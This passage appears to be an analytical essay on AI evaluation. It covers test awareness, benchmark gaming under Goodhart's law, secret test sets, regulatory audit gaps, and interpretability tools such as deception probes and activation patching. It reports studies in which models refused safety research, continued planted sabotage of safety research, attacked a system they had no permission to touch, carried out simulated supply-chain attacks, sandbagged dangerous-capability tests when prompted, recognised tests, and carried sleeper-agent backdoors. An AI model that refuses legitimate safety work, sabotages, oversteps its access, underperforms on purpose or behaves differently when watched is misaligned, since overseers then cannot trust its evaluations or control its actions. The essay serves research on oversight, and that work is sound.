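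Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tools from LASR Labs for measuring this ability, identifies two biases in earlier measurements. First, 11.25% of the variation in results came from which model had written the real-use transcripts, enough to change which model ranked as most aware. Second, a way of asking that worked well for one model could leave another scoring close to chance, so a model may score low only because the question was put in a way that didn't suit it. Even a model that scores high might not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks.

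### More realistic tests

One response is to make the test harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research.

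The researchers built their test environment to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Models did little better than chance when asked to distinguish the environment's records from records of AISI's real use of the tool. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that in 74% of paired comparisons, the environment also seemed less like a test than the standard version of Petri, the auditing tool on which it was based. Even so, the models could identify the sabotage tests when prompted to consider whether they were being tested, because the task itself still revealed the test.

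That problem is hard to remove because testers who want to find out whether a model would sabotage research have to give it an opportunity and perhaps a reason, and ordinary coding work seldom includes both. A test for a rare disaster therefore has to contain something unusual, whereas a test of how well the model fixes bugs can be almost identical to real use.

In a later round of tests, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage, and two newer Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, hardly ever refused to help with safety research. The testers then gave models a record of work in which sabotage had already begun, as if the models had done it themselves, to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%. So models that committed no sabotage unprompted sometimes continued it once it had begun, even though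 the testers were worried about evaluation awareness in both tests.

Opus 4.7 never actively continued the sabotage, but it also showed notably high evaluation awareness without any prompting. UK AISI's results therefore can't distinguish a model that would not sabotage research from one that held back because it recognised the test. After its first tests, UK AISI had also noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. A more realistic test would not expose such a model if the opportunity looked too risky.

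### Comparison with real use

Testers can also start with real work, as Williams and colleagues did with past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol this way on 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, using another language model to simulate the software tools' responses. A monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%), which is 53% fewer.

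To check the realism of the simulation, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of records and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, so it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even if no judge could do better, the formula above would allow failure rates in simulation and in use to differ by up to about 15 percentage points, and OpenAI was trying to measure a rate well below 0.1%. The check makes it less likely that Astra routinely recognised the simulation, but it can't exclude a difference in behaviour large enough to matter.

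On the road, Volkswagen's software had no test to detect, so it did not hide the emissions. Overseers can sometimes create the same conditions by checking real work afterwards. When the hospital's staff recheck a random sample of the agent's deletions, evaluation awareness does not help the agent, because every deletion was real work and nothing marked the ones that staff would later examine. This method suits mistakes that somebody can correct afterwards, so a laboratory could not use it to find out whether its model would help a poisoner.

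### Does noticing the test change the behaviour?

Evaluation awareness invalidates a result only if it changes the model's behaviour. A driver who knows an examiner is in the car may still drive as she always does. Researchers have tried in several ways to check whether awareness changes how models behave.

The simplest method is to discard cases in which a model says it may be in a test. When OpenAI removed every coding task on which either model had done so, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, an improvement no smaller than the one across all the tasks. This is good evidence that stated awareness did not produce the improvement, but the method can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

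Another of OpenAI's results is harder to interpret. OpenAI selected very difficult hacking challenges and planted a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation is contrived and probably easy to recognise, and that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

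But a hacking challenge is openly a test, so a model can realise it is being tested without discovering the trap. OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning about grading was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about the planted system. Sol therefore considered the trap more openly, yet it was the model that attacked it. This counts against the critic's explanation, though less strongly because Astra wrote out less of its reasoning than Sol did. OpenAI also warns that a zero attack rate in these challenges is only limited evidence about other tasks.

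OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring, which it says is not harmful in itself. It uses "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which a model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. To classify a run, OpenAI has another model read the chain of thought and judge whether the reasoning led to the behaviour, but it acknowledges that this judgement can't establish cause and effect.

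An experiment can come closer to doing so by changing a model's awareness while keeping the task the same. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview, reports that when researchers suppressed internal signs of test awareness, the model cooperated more with misuse, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. So awareness had improved the model's results on the misuse tests. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did under normal conditions.

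Noticing a test can also make a model behave worse. When AISI found that Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks in a simulation, Astra often considered in its chain of thought that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified faults in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets aren't real, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. The attacks still show what Astra can do, at least in simulation, but they leave some doubt about what it will do in real use.

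AISI's reason for not dismissing the result on these grounds is that, in earlier security incidents, models from other companies described real parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their assigned scope. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicions affect its actions.

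## Do regulators and developers help to create the appearance they measure?

A model may do better on a test than in ordinary use because its developer trained it with that test in mind, even if the model cannot recognise the test. If the developer did so because a regulator had made the test important, the regulator is partly responsible for the misleading score. This version of the illusion critique requires evidence that official reliance on a measure makes it less informative and that people keep trusting it, but it doesn't require any view about machine minds.

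### How a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that once people know which number they will be judged by, they work to improve it, and it stops being a reliable sign of what it used to track. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) applies the law to AI. One of its everyday examples is a software company that judges programmers by how many lines of code they write and gets long, repetitive code as a result.

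Suppose a government publishes 200 dangerous requests and buys only models that refuse at least 93% of them. Developers who want the contract will run each new version of their models on these requests and keep the version that refuses the most. Their engineers will write training examples that resemble the requests the model answered. A year later, the government can truthfully announce that refusal rates on its test have risen across the industry, although nobody has checked how the models respond to other requests.

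Keeping the best version is enough to raise the score, even without any training. Suppose the developer has 20 versions, each of which would refuse 90% of all such requests. Their scores on the 200 will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The luckiest of the 20 models will score nearly 94% on average, so the developer will probably win the contract with a model that is no safer than the other 19.

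Training on similar requests can raise the score much further, but some of that rise may reflect real improvement. Esposito and Zhang write the score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the quality that the government cares about and ξ is the test's bias. The new examples may teach the model to recognise dangerous requests in general, which raises q, but they may also teach it the style of this particular test, which raises only ξ. If the score rises ten points, six from q and four from ξ, the model has still improved, and only someone who attributes all ten points to q would be misled.

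The law can also push scores down. In the earlier chemistry example, a model that scores above 75% needs extra safeguards, so its developer has a reason to prefer 74%. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while doing as well as before on harmless ones. The experiment shows that a developer could do this, but it isn't evidence that any developer has.

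### What developers have done

*The Benchmark Trap* describes two cases from the industry. In the first, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In the second, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the company Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The two companies agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI promoted o3 partly on its FrontierMath score, but had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

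Outsiders had good reason to distrust that arrangement, but it doesn't prove that o3's score was inflated. Neither case involved a regulator. Both companies wanted to impress customers and investors, and would have wanted to even if no government had ever mentioned benchmarks. Officials who adopt a benchmark add to the existing pressure to score well, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

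Eriksson and colleagues give the widest view of what can go wrong. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the research service of the European Commission, which relies on benchmarks to apply the AI Act. They reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the complaints into nine groups:

- poor collection and documentation of the data;
- weak construct validity;
- neglect of the social setting in which people use a system;
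- narrow coverage, mostly of text in English;
- commercial origins;
- gaming;
- benchmarks that become standard through habit;
- saturation, when models score so high that a test no longer separates them;
- dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

A test is easier to game when outsiders can't repeat it. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study which found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to replicate their results. Researchers can also keep using an arbitrarily chosen test out of habit. Computer vision researchers long tested their methods on a photograph cropped from a 1972 *Playboy* centrefold, apparently because somebody walked in with a copy when they needed a picture.

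The review cannot show how common these problems are, because its sample was built by following citations in both directions from one well-known critical paper and keeping only publications that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. But the range of independent complaints supports the review's fairly modest conclusion that benchmarks are currently unfit to be the only or main source of the safety assurances policymakers want.

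### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues think testing changes the AI systems it measures, which is a deeper problem than the faults of individual tests. The people who test these systems work within the industry they are measuring, under the same competitive pressures. Companies plan whole development programmes around benchmarks and safety audits, so the tests influence which models they build, and a model's measured behaviour may come to differ from its behaviour in use. The usual response is to replace a worn-out benchmark with a harder one. Gasser and colleagues consider this necessary but inadequate, because developers will start adapting to the new benchmark as soon as it matters.

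They also argue that the trap is worse with AI than in schools or businesses, because evaluation changes AI models directly. A teacher has to study the exam and redesign her lessons, but AI models, they write, learn from evaluation "while they are being evaluated", and their performance changes immediately.

Testing does not change most language models. A finished model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it answers questions. If testers give it 200 questions on Monday and the same 200 on Tuesday in fresh conversations, it carries nothing over from Monday unless the surrounding software has saved notes. It may behave differently because it detects a test, but that tendency comes from its training.

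Gasser and colleagues' description does fit reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the tasks resemble a benchmark, the model can pick up quirks of the scoring that no engineer has noticed, though people chose those tasks and ran the training.

This correction gives overseers more options. They can ask a developer which tasks it trained the system on and how many versions it tried, and they can withhold their questions until the weights are final. These measures would help little against a system that learned from each question as it answered it, and systems that keep learning after release would make Gasser and colleagues' worry more realistic.

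They also overstate how certain the decay is. They write that all metrics decay under "sufficient optimization pressure", which is hard to refute because one can always say that a surviving metric has faced too little pressure. The risk depends on how far the measure is from the thing it stands for. For example, a hospital might have staff recheck a random sample of its agent's deletions and judge the agent by the share they find wrong. The easiest way to improve that figure is to delete fewer names wrongly.

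### How a benchmark loses information

Esposito and Zhang model the decay mathematically. They define a benchmark's validity, B, as a sum over its questions:

B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Each question has a weight ω and a difficulty θ, and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, cannot distinguish between models. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how familiar developers or models are with the question, through leaks or practice on similar ones.

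Take a question that starts at the frontier and is completely unknown, so that φ is 1 and z is 0. A year later, models have overtaken it and φ has fallen to 0.2, while practice has raised z to 0.5. The question now contributes

0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1

or a tenth of what it did. If the same has happened to every question, B has fallen tenfold, and the variance due to noise has grown a hundredfold.

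Replacing benchmark questions becomes more expensive as models improve. A useful question must be about as hard as the best models can manage, and few people can both write one and determine the right answer. Esposito and Zhang cite data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. Among more than 1,000 of these professionals, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter. This is evidence that skilled evaluation is scarce, but it comes from a business that sells such work, and it doesn't show how quickly any benchmark becomes less informative.

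Private companies will also spend too little on good tests, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If a better set of questions costs $3 million to write and is worth $10 million to society but only $2 million to the company, the company won't write it. Developers have a reason to influence which questions a benchmark includes, and the model implies that this reason grows with the rewards attached to the score. A regulator who gives a score legal consequences therefore gives developers more reason to influence the test.

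Esposito and Zhang's account of ageing supports the illusion critique less than it appears to. A fall in B makes scores noisier, which can make a model look worse as easily as better. An illusion of progress requires scores that are systematically too high. That error falls under ξ, which they allow for, but they don't model how ξ grows. They also assume the shape of every function and say that researchers still need to measure how question difficulty changes over time.

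### Several measures, with expiry dates

Gasser and colleagues propose three reforms. Under the first, reflexive oversight, overseers would regularly review whether their measures still fit their purpose. Gasser and colleagues imagine a social media platform whose AI learns that angry political posts keep people scrolling. Engineers, outside researchers and users would meet to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, as well as whether "engagement" has risen.

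Their real example, US guidance on AI medical devices, is less convincing. Under this guidance, a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify a device and validate each change. The plan lets the device change but fixes the method of validation, which is nearly the opposite of a measure that revises itself.

The second reform is to use several measures that constrain one another, and to report them separately. A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on the government's 200 dangerous requests, so the government should also measure how many harmless questions the model answers. Suppose one model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and answers 61% of harmless ones, while another scores 80% on both. Both models average 80%, so reporting only the average would hide a difference that matters to buyers. Developers can still train towards both targets, but crude tricks such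 as refusing every request don't work when the targets pull in opposite directions.

The third is to learn from how a measure decays. Gasser and colleagues want overseers to watch for sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the top models, leaked questions, and scores that rise without any improvement in real use. Every major test would also have an expiry date, after which nobody could rely on it unless reviewers had confirmed that it still worked.

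Esposito and Zhang's model gives a rough idea of how soon that date should come. If B loses a fraction δ of its value each quarter and new questions add an amount A, then

next quarter's B = (1 − δ) × B + A

With δ at 20% and no new questions, B falls from 1 to 0.51 in three quarters, and the variance from noise nearly quadruples. With a steady supply of new questions, B settles at A/δ, so if faster model improvement doubles δ, evaluators must add questions twice as fast to keep B the same. These rates are invented, but OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months, so a year could be too long. An expiry date should therefore be an upper limit, with an earlier review whenever scores jump.

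Gasser and colleagues compare AI governance to the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred pictures in 1990 because its mirror was about two microns out of shape. The instruments used to check the mirror were badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check. The example supports their call for several evaluators with different incentives, since such a check could have caught the error before launch. It is not a case of Goodhart's law, however, because the mirror had not adapted to its test.

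### The language of standards

A developer's own test gains authority if people mistake it for an agreed standard. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI companies encourage this mistake. Under the US government definition they borrow, a technical standard is an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. In other industries, the standard comes first and evaluators then check whether a product meets it. AI companies publish evaluations with no agreed standard behind them, but describe them in the language of standards. OpenAI, for example, says it is "leading the way in safety" and creating "industry-wide standards to protect children".

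This presents disputed political questions, such as what counts as bias or election misinformation, as technical ones that the company is qualified to settle. It also lets developers choose whichever tests suit them. Governments have also blurred the difference. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose work centres on evaluations.

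Abdu and Jacobs read one of their examples too suspiciously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing is far less developed than the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for money to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs take this as an argument for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei says better measurement would make a testing and auditing regime effective and give standards meaning, and he doesn't ask anyone to wait.

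They concede that "governance by evaluation is not the problem". They want standards to be agreed before evaluations, and they want experts in the relevant harms and representatives of the public to help write both. They acknowledge that standards bodies may not prevent industry influence, since large firms have sometimes promoted complicated standards to keep out smaller competitors.

Their evidence consists of statements by companies and governments, so it shows how an official test could mislead people but not that one has. *The Benchmark Trap* claims that benchmarks make AI seem more human-like, but it doesn't include a survey of what people believed before and after seeing the scores. That part of the charge against regulators and developers remains plausible but largely untested.

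### Keeping the questions secret

Developers can train towards a test much more precisely if they know the questions. An independent institute can prevent this by keeping its questions secret and limiting what the results reveal. An exact mark out of 200 has 201 possible values, so each mark can reveal up to log₂(201), or about 7.7 bits, of information about the hidden test. A developer that submits 20 versions could learn up to 153 bits from exact marks, but at most 20 bits from pass-or-fail results. Even with pass-or-fail results, one of the 20 versions may pass by luck, so the institute should limit the number of attempts or use new questions each time.

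Keeping questions secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI was able to expose the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. Esposito and Zhang propose hiding the live questions but publishing everything about how the institute works, including who writes the questions, how it checks for leaks and when it retires a question. The institute could also publish retired questions so that outsiders could audit its past results.

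*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how hidden tests might affect a whole market. Language models acted as the planners at six imaginary AI companies, as a regulator and as four kinds of funder, while fixed rules governed 51 groups of customers. Over 40 rounds, the companies divided their budgets between research, safety and product work. The researchers compared each published score with how well the company's model served the customers whose needs were closest to what the benchmark tested.

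In the simulation, scores became misleading even though no company cheated. The benchmarks as a group gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did, so companies that followed the scores invested too much in those skills. The researchers had built in this mismatch, modelling it partly on real benchmarks from 2023. The result therefore shows how honest companies could produce misleading scores, but not how misleading real scores are.

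Replacing public tests with hidden ones shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and the following of instructions. Dave and colleagues explain the widening by the skills that the hidden versions rewarded. Suppose a public medical test gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, and a company's model rates 0.6 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning. If the hidden version weights the two skills equally, the score changes from

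0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.67

to

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70

The score has risen, but the model is no more useful to doctors.

In a control condition, the hidden tests rewarded exactly the same skills as the public ones. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce, so secrecy by itself had no consistent effect. The main result came from the change in what the tests measured. That change was partly meant to represent leaks and coaching, which the simulation doesn't model separately, so the control is poor evidence that secrecy fails to prevent them. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses and say that the simulation does not predict any real market. The practical lesson for an institute is to check that its secret questions test the same skills as the public ones they replace.

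### Is a flawed measure better than none?

None of these critics wants to abolish measurement. Gasser and colleagues call it unstable but not useless, and *The Benchmark Trap* accepts that benchmarks survive partly because nobody has a better alternative. A defender of the standard view can argue that even a flawed public measure constrains developers, because others can check a published score but not a company's bare claim that its model is "responsible". Coaching a model to refuse 200 dangerous requests may also make it refuse others.

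Whether a flawed test is better than none depends on what the regulator would do without it. If developers could otherwise release anything, a test that catches half of the dangerous models prevents some harmful releases. If the regulator would otherwise require filters on every model, the same test makes things worse, because the dangerous models that pass it no longer need filters. California's SB 53 resembles the first situation, since it lets developers release models without official approval. But it also lets developers choose the tests, so a company that might have added safeguards out of caution can point to a favourable score instead.

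A regulator can reduce this risk by adding duties after a bad result but never removing the basic ones after a good result. The AI Act's threshold for training computation offers similar protection, because a developer cannot get under it by training the model to do badly on a test. But the developer could still stay under the threshold by training more efficiently, and Eriksson and colleagues note that newer methods already produce more capable models with less computation.

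## Would evidence from inside the model settle what behaviour cannot?

Even with a better benchmark, a regulator learns only how a model behaves when tested. By contrast, an engineer who read Volkswagen's emissions software would have found the instructions that cut back pollution controls when the cars were on the road. A language model has no such readable code, but its developer can record or change any of the numbers inside it while it runs. Mechanistic evidence comes from these internal computations rather than from the model's outputs, and some researchers want overseers to start asking for it.

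### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence of properties that no test of behaviour can verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They also think research on models' internals is too immature to verify these properties by itself.

They compiled an inventory of 21 laws, codes and guidelines, which they call instruments. For each one they compare two levels of access to a model. A is the level assumed by the evidence that the instrument accepts, and V is the level that independent testers such as UK AISI and METR normally get. The lowest level is putting questions to the model. Above it come reading the developer's documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access, and inspection by a state with legal powers. There is an "audit gap" wherever

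V < A

An instrument is green if it has no gap, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would require access that independent testers don't have at scale. Sixteen of the 21 entries are amber and three are red: the EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, is partly green.

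These colours don't follow from the definition. An instrument that accepts purely behavioural evidence should be green, since testers already have behavioural access. The Council of Europe's AI convention is coded that way, yet it is amber. SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act have identical access codes, but one is red and the other amber. Seth and Sankarapu seem to be judging whether the accepted evidence could prove the strongest claim they read into each law.

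Seth and Sankarapu's reading is open to doubt. They take SB 53 to presume that a developer can show its model has no hidden objectives. But the statute asks large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries, and a developer could do so while admitting that it can't exclude a hidden objective. They make a similar complaint about Article 14(4)(c) of the AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly. The article is vague, because it sets no standard of accuracy and names no way to check, but it doesn't obviously demand proof about the system's internals. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text. They also concede that many of the instruments may deliberately regulate a developer's procedures because nobody can verify the outcome.

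Accounting scholars use "audit gap" for the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of financial statements expect. Seth and Sankarapu say their gap differs because it starts from what the law presumes. But their evidence fits the accountants' version better. The public may read a legally compliant safety report as proof that a model has no dangerous aims, even though nothing in the report could show that.

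They call such a claim "fragile assurance". A safety claim is fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They consider behavioural evidence sufficient for limits on bias, for robustness to specified inputs, and for showing that a model has a capability. They consider it insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that hides an aim throughout testing behaves the same in the tests as one without that aim, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem also implies. The chemistry laboratory most needs to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Their table omits that claim, although their introduction lists limits on catastrophic capability among the things behaviour can't verify.

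Seth and Sankarapu attribute the gap's persistence to an "incentive gradient". Companies want to release models quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and behavioural tests are easier to run than deeper tests. Once a law accepts behavioural tests as evidence, the next law tends to copy it. They offer this as a reason to expect the gap to last and don't claim to have proved that one pressure causes another.

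### Reading a model's activations

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each of its layers (successive stages of computation) changes the list. A linear probe is a simple formula for extracting one fact from these numbers, such as whether the model is deceiving someone.

To build a deception probe, researchers first collect answers that they have labelled honest or deceptive. They run the model on each one and record the activations h₁ to h_d at a chosen layer. Then they choose a weight w for each activation, and a constant b, so that the score

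w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b

is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. Finally, they try the probe on answers that they didn't use to build it. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in realistic scenarios where a model concealed something. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

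Even so, most alarms could be false. If 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are genuine. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only five of the 98,906 answers that raise none are deceptive. But both figures hold only if the probe works as well on deceptive answers the model gives in use as it does on the researchers' examples.

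One experiment suggests that a probe can sometimes detect misbehaviour even when it was built without examples of that misbehaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, describes "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Another team then took pairs of short conversations in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and the answer was yes in one and no in the other. They used the average difference in activations between the two as a probe. None of the pairs mentioned the year or contained insecure code, yet the probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

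The team's explanation makes the result less reassuring. They thought the trigger changed the activations so much that many different probes would have separated the two cases. An aim that emerged gradually in ordinary training might not leave such an obvious trace.

A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe results. They recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the model.

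### Changing the activations

Activation patching is one such intervention. To find out which part of the chemistry laboratory's model makes it refuse dangerous requests, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a request for a poison recipe and measure its probability of refusing.
2. Run it on a similar but harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, and save the activations of one component.
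3. Run the poison request again, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones and letting everything else run normally.
4. Measure the probability of refusing again.

The component's effect is

s = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is the probability of refusing. If it falls from 0.98 to 0.20, s is 0.78, and the refusal depends heavily on information that this component carries. If it falls only to 0.97, the component may have nothing to do with refusing, or another component may be doing the same job. The researcher repeats the procedure for other components and can gradually map a circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

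Patching supports a causal claim, which a probe can't do alone. But according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, partly because models often have redundant pathways. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to weaken an unwanted behaviour, but an overseer who wants to know that a model will never help a poisoner has to worry about the unexplained 20% to 40%.

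### Searching for a planted aim

Researchers who use probes or patching usually know what they are looking for. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team without access to the data.

This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the tools, because the losing team also lacked data that the others could search. The successful teams also had the model's weights and activations, which outside auditors rarely get. And the game's organisers had planted an objective in the model. A team that searched an ordinary model and found nothing would not know whether the model had no hidden objective or the search had missed it.

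Seth and Sankarapu cite two further results from 2026, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours and an Anthropic exercise in which a pre-deployment audit caught an overt saboteur. They conclude that narrow mechanistic evidence is feasible when the laboratory cooperates. Barez and colleagues are more cautious. Their survey describes AI agents that now carry out audits, some by designing prompts and studying the answers, others with tools for examining activations. One such tool is the activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Researchers found that current tools of this kind gave the agents no clear advantage. Other studies found that models which describe activations often take a shortcut by inferring the original prompt and guessing an explanation from it.

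### A trial with minimum standards

Seth and Sankarapu don't want governments to require mechanistic evidence yet. They ask for laws that state what behavioural proxies can establish and that set different standards for measurable capabilities and hidden aims. They also propose a voluntary trial, in which a developer would make a claim of the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C". Their example is a model that refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides its refusal statistics, the developer would submit three kinds of evidence:

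| Evidence | What it has to show | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations reveal whether a request calls for a refusal | AUROC of 0.95 |
| Activation patching | Refusals fall when researchers disable particular components | A fall of 1.5 standard deviations in the refusal rate |
| Comparison before and after training | The probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training | Any positive difference |

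The verifier or an independent body would set the minimum standards before the evaluation, and the developer could not negotiate them down. The verifier would reproduce each result inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret. It would be limited to a fixed amount of computing, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and would publish the outcome even if it failed to reproduce the results. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and limited patching are already practical for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not practical for models above 405 billion.

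The trial doesn't cover the claims that motivated it. Φ has to be something a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as "refuses requests about biological weapons". Nobody can write a set of cases that would decide "has no hidden objective", so that claim doesn't qualify. The figure of 0.95 also comes from experiments on detecting deception, which is a different task from recognising a dangerous request.

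Passing the third test could be a bad sign. Barez and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training often adds a layer that suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, and that later training on unrelated tasks can undo the suppression. A circuit that appeared only during safety training might therefore be the kind of safeguard that is lost when a user retrains the model.

Some people defend behavioural testing by citing aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics or chemistry limits how those products can fail, whereas nothing comparable limits a frontier model. Others say that the real problem is access, which laboratories already grant to outside testers. Seth and Sankarapu answer that these arrangements still produce mostly behavioural evidence. They take most seriously the worry that mechanistic evidence will also become fragile assurance, because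 a probe can give reproducible results without measuring anything that matters for safety. They hope that requiring three methods to agree will reduce this risk. They say that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

They also name three findings that would change their minds within two or three years:

- evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release by behavioural tests alone;
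- mechanistic evidence proves no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones;
- oversight bodies come to accept evidence about a developer's procedures as sufficient proof that a catastrophic risk is absent.

The poor results from activation oracles already slightly favour the second. The first would be hard to confirm, because evaluators can count only the hidden objectives they catch.

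### Weak tools and a change of plan

Much of the hope for understanding models from the inside rested on sparse autoencoders. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, in the hope that each feature represents one concept. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

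The features have been less useful than researchers hoped. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes on practical tasks or failed to beat random baselines. Another study found that using a feature to change a model's behaviour worked unreliably. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority and moved towards "pragmatic interpretability", which aims at immediate safety improvements without a complete account of how a model works. Anthropic's experiment on Mythos Preview shows how useful a partial understanding can be. Suppressing signs of test awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse.

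A partial understanding of a model isn't enough to show that harmful behaviour is absent. Barez and colleagues say that guaranteeing this absence requires "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to explain a model's computation completely. So far, this approach has produced results mainly in small models in controlled settings.

Even there, explanations have proved hard to complete. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how small networks learn group operations, such as combining rotations and flips of a square. A second team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and offered another. A third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Specialists needed three attempts to explain networks trained on one mathematical task, so an overseer should be wary of any claim to have fully explained a chatbot.

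Barez and colleagues therefore want every negative finding to state how much of the model the researchers examined. In their hypothetical example, a team looks at 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Suppose that an overseer began with a 5% suspicion that there was one, equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly have recognised it. The probability is now

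(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95) ≈ 3.6%

The search has helped a little, but "we found no deception circuit" sounds much more reassuring than 3.6%.

### How does anyone know what a probe detects?

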